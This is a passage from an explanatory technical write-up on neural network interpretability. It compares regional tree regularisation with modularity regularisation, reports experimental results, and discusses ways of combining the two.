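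### Separate trees for different regions

One short tree may not be able to describe a network on every kind of input. For example, doctors don't expect the same rules to apply to surgical patients and heart patients. Wu and colleagues therefore divided the inputs into regions that experts had chosen and fitted a separate tree to the network's predictions in each.

Penalising the sum of the regions' path lengths gave poor results. Suppose one region has a path length of 2 and another has 8. The network can cut the total from 10 to 8 by giving the same answer for every input in the first region, which makes it useless there and leaves the second region as complicated as before. The researchers instead penalised only the region with the longest path, so simplifying the first region no longer reduces the penalty.

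Training then took about nine times as many passes through the data, because two regions tended to alternate as the most complex. The final version penalises the few most complex regions together, which avoided the delay. The researchers tested it on a toy problem with five regions and only 250 training examples.

| Training | Test accuracy | Average path length within regions |
|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 83.0% | 17.9 |
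| L2 | 85.5% | 16.1 |
| One tree for everything | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| Regional trees, sum of path lengths | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| Regional trees, longest path only | 92.9% | 8.1 |
| Regional trees, a few of the longest | 93.1% | 8.2 |

The regional methods had an advantage here because the researchers gave them the boundaries where the true rule changed. On four standard datasets, the researchers instead used regions found by automatic clustering, and regional trees still gave the best accuracy at short path lengths. The single-tree method did not improve when it was given each example's region as an extra input. On these datasets and the two medical ones, the networks and their trees agreed 88 to 91 per cent of the time.

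This study also casts doubt on the original method's reliability. In 2017, the researchers had reported that seven of ten strongly regularised networks produced trees with identical structure. Two years later, they wrote that repeated runs of the single-tree method often ended in different solutions and that its path-length estimates were very sensitive to the training settings. They made the estimates more accurate by blending recent sets of weights to create extra examples and by removing randomness from the tree-fitting step. On intensive-care data, a full pass of ordinary training took 2.4 seconds, while training the estimator took 21 seconds for a single tree and 40 seconds for five regions, so total training time depends heavily on how often the estimator needs retraining.

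### Two penalties with opposite blind spots

Tree regularisation restricts what a network computes, and modularity regularisation restricts how it is built.

| | Tree regularisation | Modularity regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| What it penalises | The path length of a tree that imitates the predictions | Connections between groups of neurons |
| Gradient | Estimated by a second network | Usually calculated directly from the weights |
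| What people get | An approximate explanation in terms of the inputs | Parts that they still have to explain |
| Faithfulness | Agreement of 81 to 93 per cent in the 2017 tests | An exact description of the wiring, but none of its function |
| Main cost | Fitting trees and training an estimator with an input for every weight | A sum over the weights if the groups are fixed, and more for eigenvalues |
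| What a low penalty guarantees | Few questions on a typical path through the imitating tree | Little connection weight between groups, relative to the total |

The rescaling trick from earlier sections can make a network look far more modular without changing its predictions, so the true path length stays the same. (The estimate might still change, because the second network takes the weights as input.) Reversing the sign of one weight can completely change the network's predictions, and with them the tree, but it doesn't change the n-cut or the clusterability score.

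The two guarantees also hold under different conditions. Researchers measure the agreement between a network and its tree on examples that resemble the training data, and it may be much lower on unfamiliar ones. If two groups have no connections between them, neither can directly influence the other on any input. A tree cannot offer this guarantee, which matters for Filan's worry about situations that never arise in testing. But the regularisers in earlier sections mostly weakened connections instead of removing them, and a completely isolated group can still do something dangerous.

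Modularity penalties have been applied to larger networks than tree regularisation has. Golechha and colleagues used the clusterability loss on language models with tens of millions of parameters or more, whereas the largest network in *Beyond Sparsity* had about 55,000. A decision tree would also be a poor match for a language model, which takes a long text as input and chooses among tens of thousands of possible next tokens. For a small model that predicts a few outcomes from named measurements, however, tree regularisation is probably more useful, because a doctor can read the tree and object to it but can't do that with a list of weakly connected groups of neurons.

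### Combining the two

Both penalties can be added to the same loss, and for some tasks they should complement each other. Suppose a network receives eight pixels, each on or off at random, and must determine whether the number of lit pixels is even in both the left half and the right half. A single tree has to test all four pixels on the left and, if the number lit is even, all four on the right. The average path length is 6, but the complete tree contains 135 tests, because it repeats the tests for the right half after every even result on the left.

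A modular network could have one group of neurons for each half. The tree for each group needs 15 questions, and a third tree that combines their answers needs 2, for a total of 32. This method is much easier to learn. Penalising path length alone would not encourage the division, because the three trees take an average of 7.5 questions per image instead of 6. A combined method would therefore work better if it also penalised the total size of the trees.

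The LessWrong post *Neural net / decision tree hybrids* proposes a related design, in which large models are built from small networks arranged in a tree or similar branching structure. Each piece would be small enough for a person to inspect and could exchange only limited information with the others. The author estimates that people might soon be able to understand pieces with 500,000 parameters. A hypothetical model with 300 trillion parameters would need 600 million such pieces, so the proposal also depends on making the whole model about a thousand times simpler.

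Explaining each group with a tree raises two further problems. First, a tree is readable only if its questions are, and a group deep inside a network takes other neurons' activations as its inputs. "Is neuron 12 above 0.4?" is no more readable than a question about a pixel. Developers might avoid this by working forward from the input, as Filan suggested for modules, and using the names of earlier groups in the trees for later ones. Second, errors would build up from group to group. If five groups work in sequence and each tree agrees with its group on 90 per cent of inputs, all five agree on only 59 per cent if the errors are independent.

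In 2017, Wu and colleagues tried a simpler combination, joining a hidden Markov model, which assigns each moment in a sequence to one of a fixed number of states, to a recurrent network that corrected its predictions. The tree penalty applied only to the network. For ventilation, the combined model reached an AUC of 0.88 with a path length of 28, while a network alone needed 60. This comparison favours the combined model because path length doesn't include the effort of understanding the hidden Markov model. On the speech task, a version with a path length of 0 still had an AUC of 0.91, with the hidden Markov model making all the distinctions. The researchers could interpret the hidden Markov model's states separately, but only because they had chosen a readable kind of model for that part before training.
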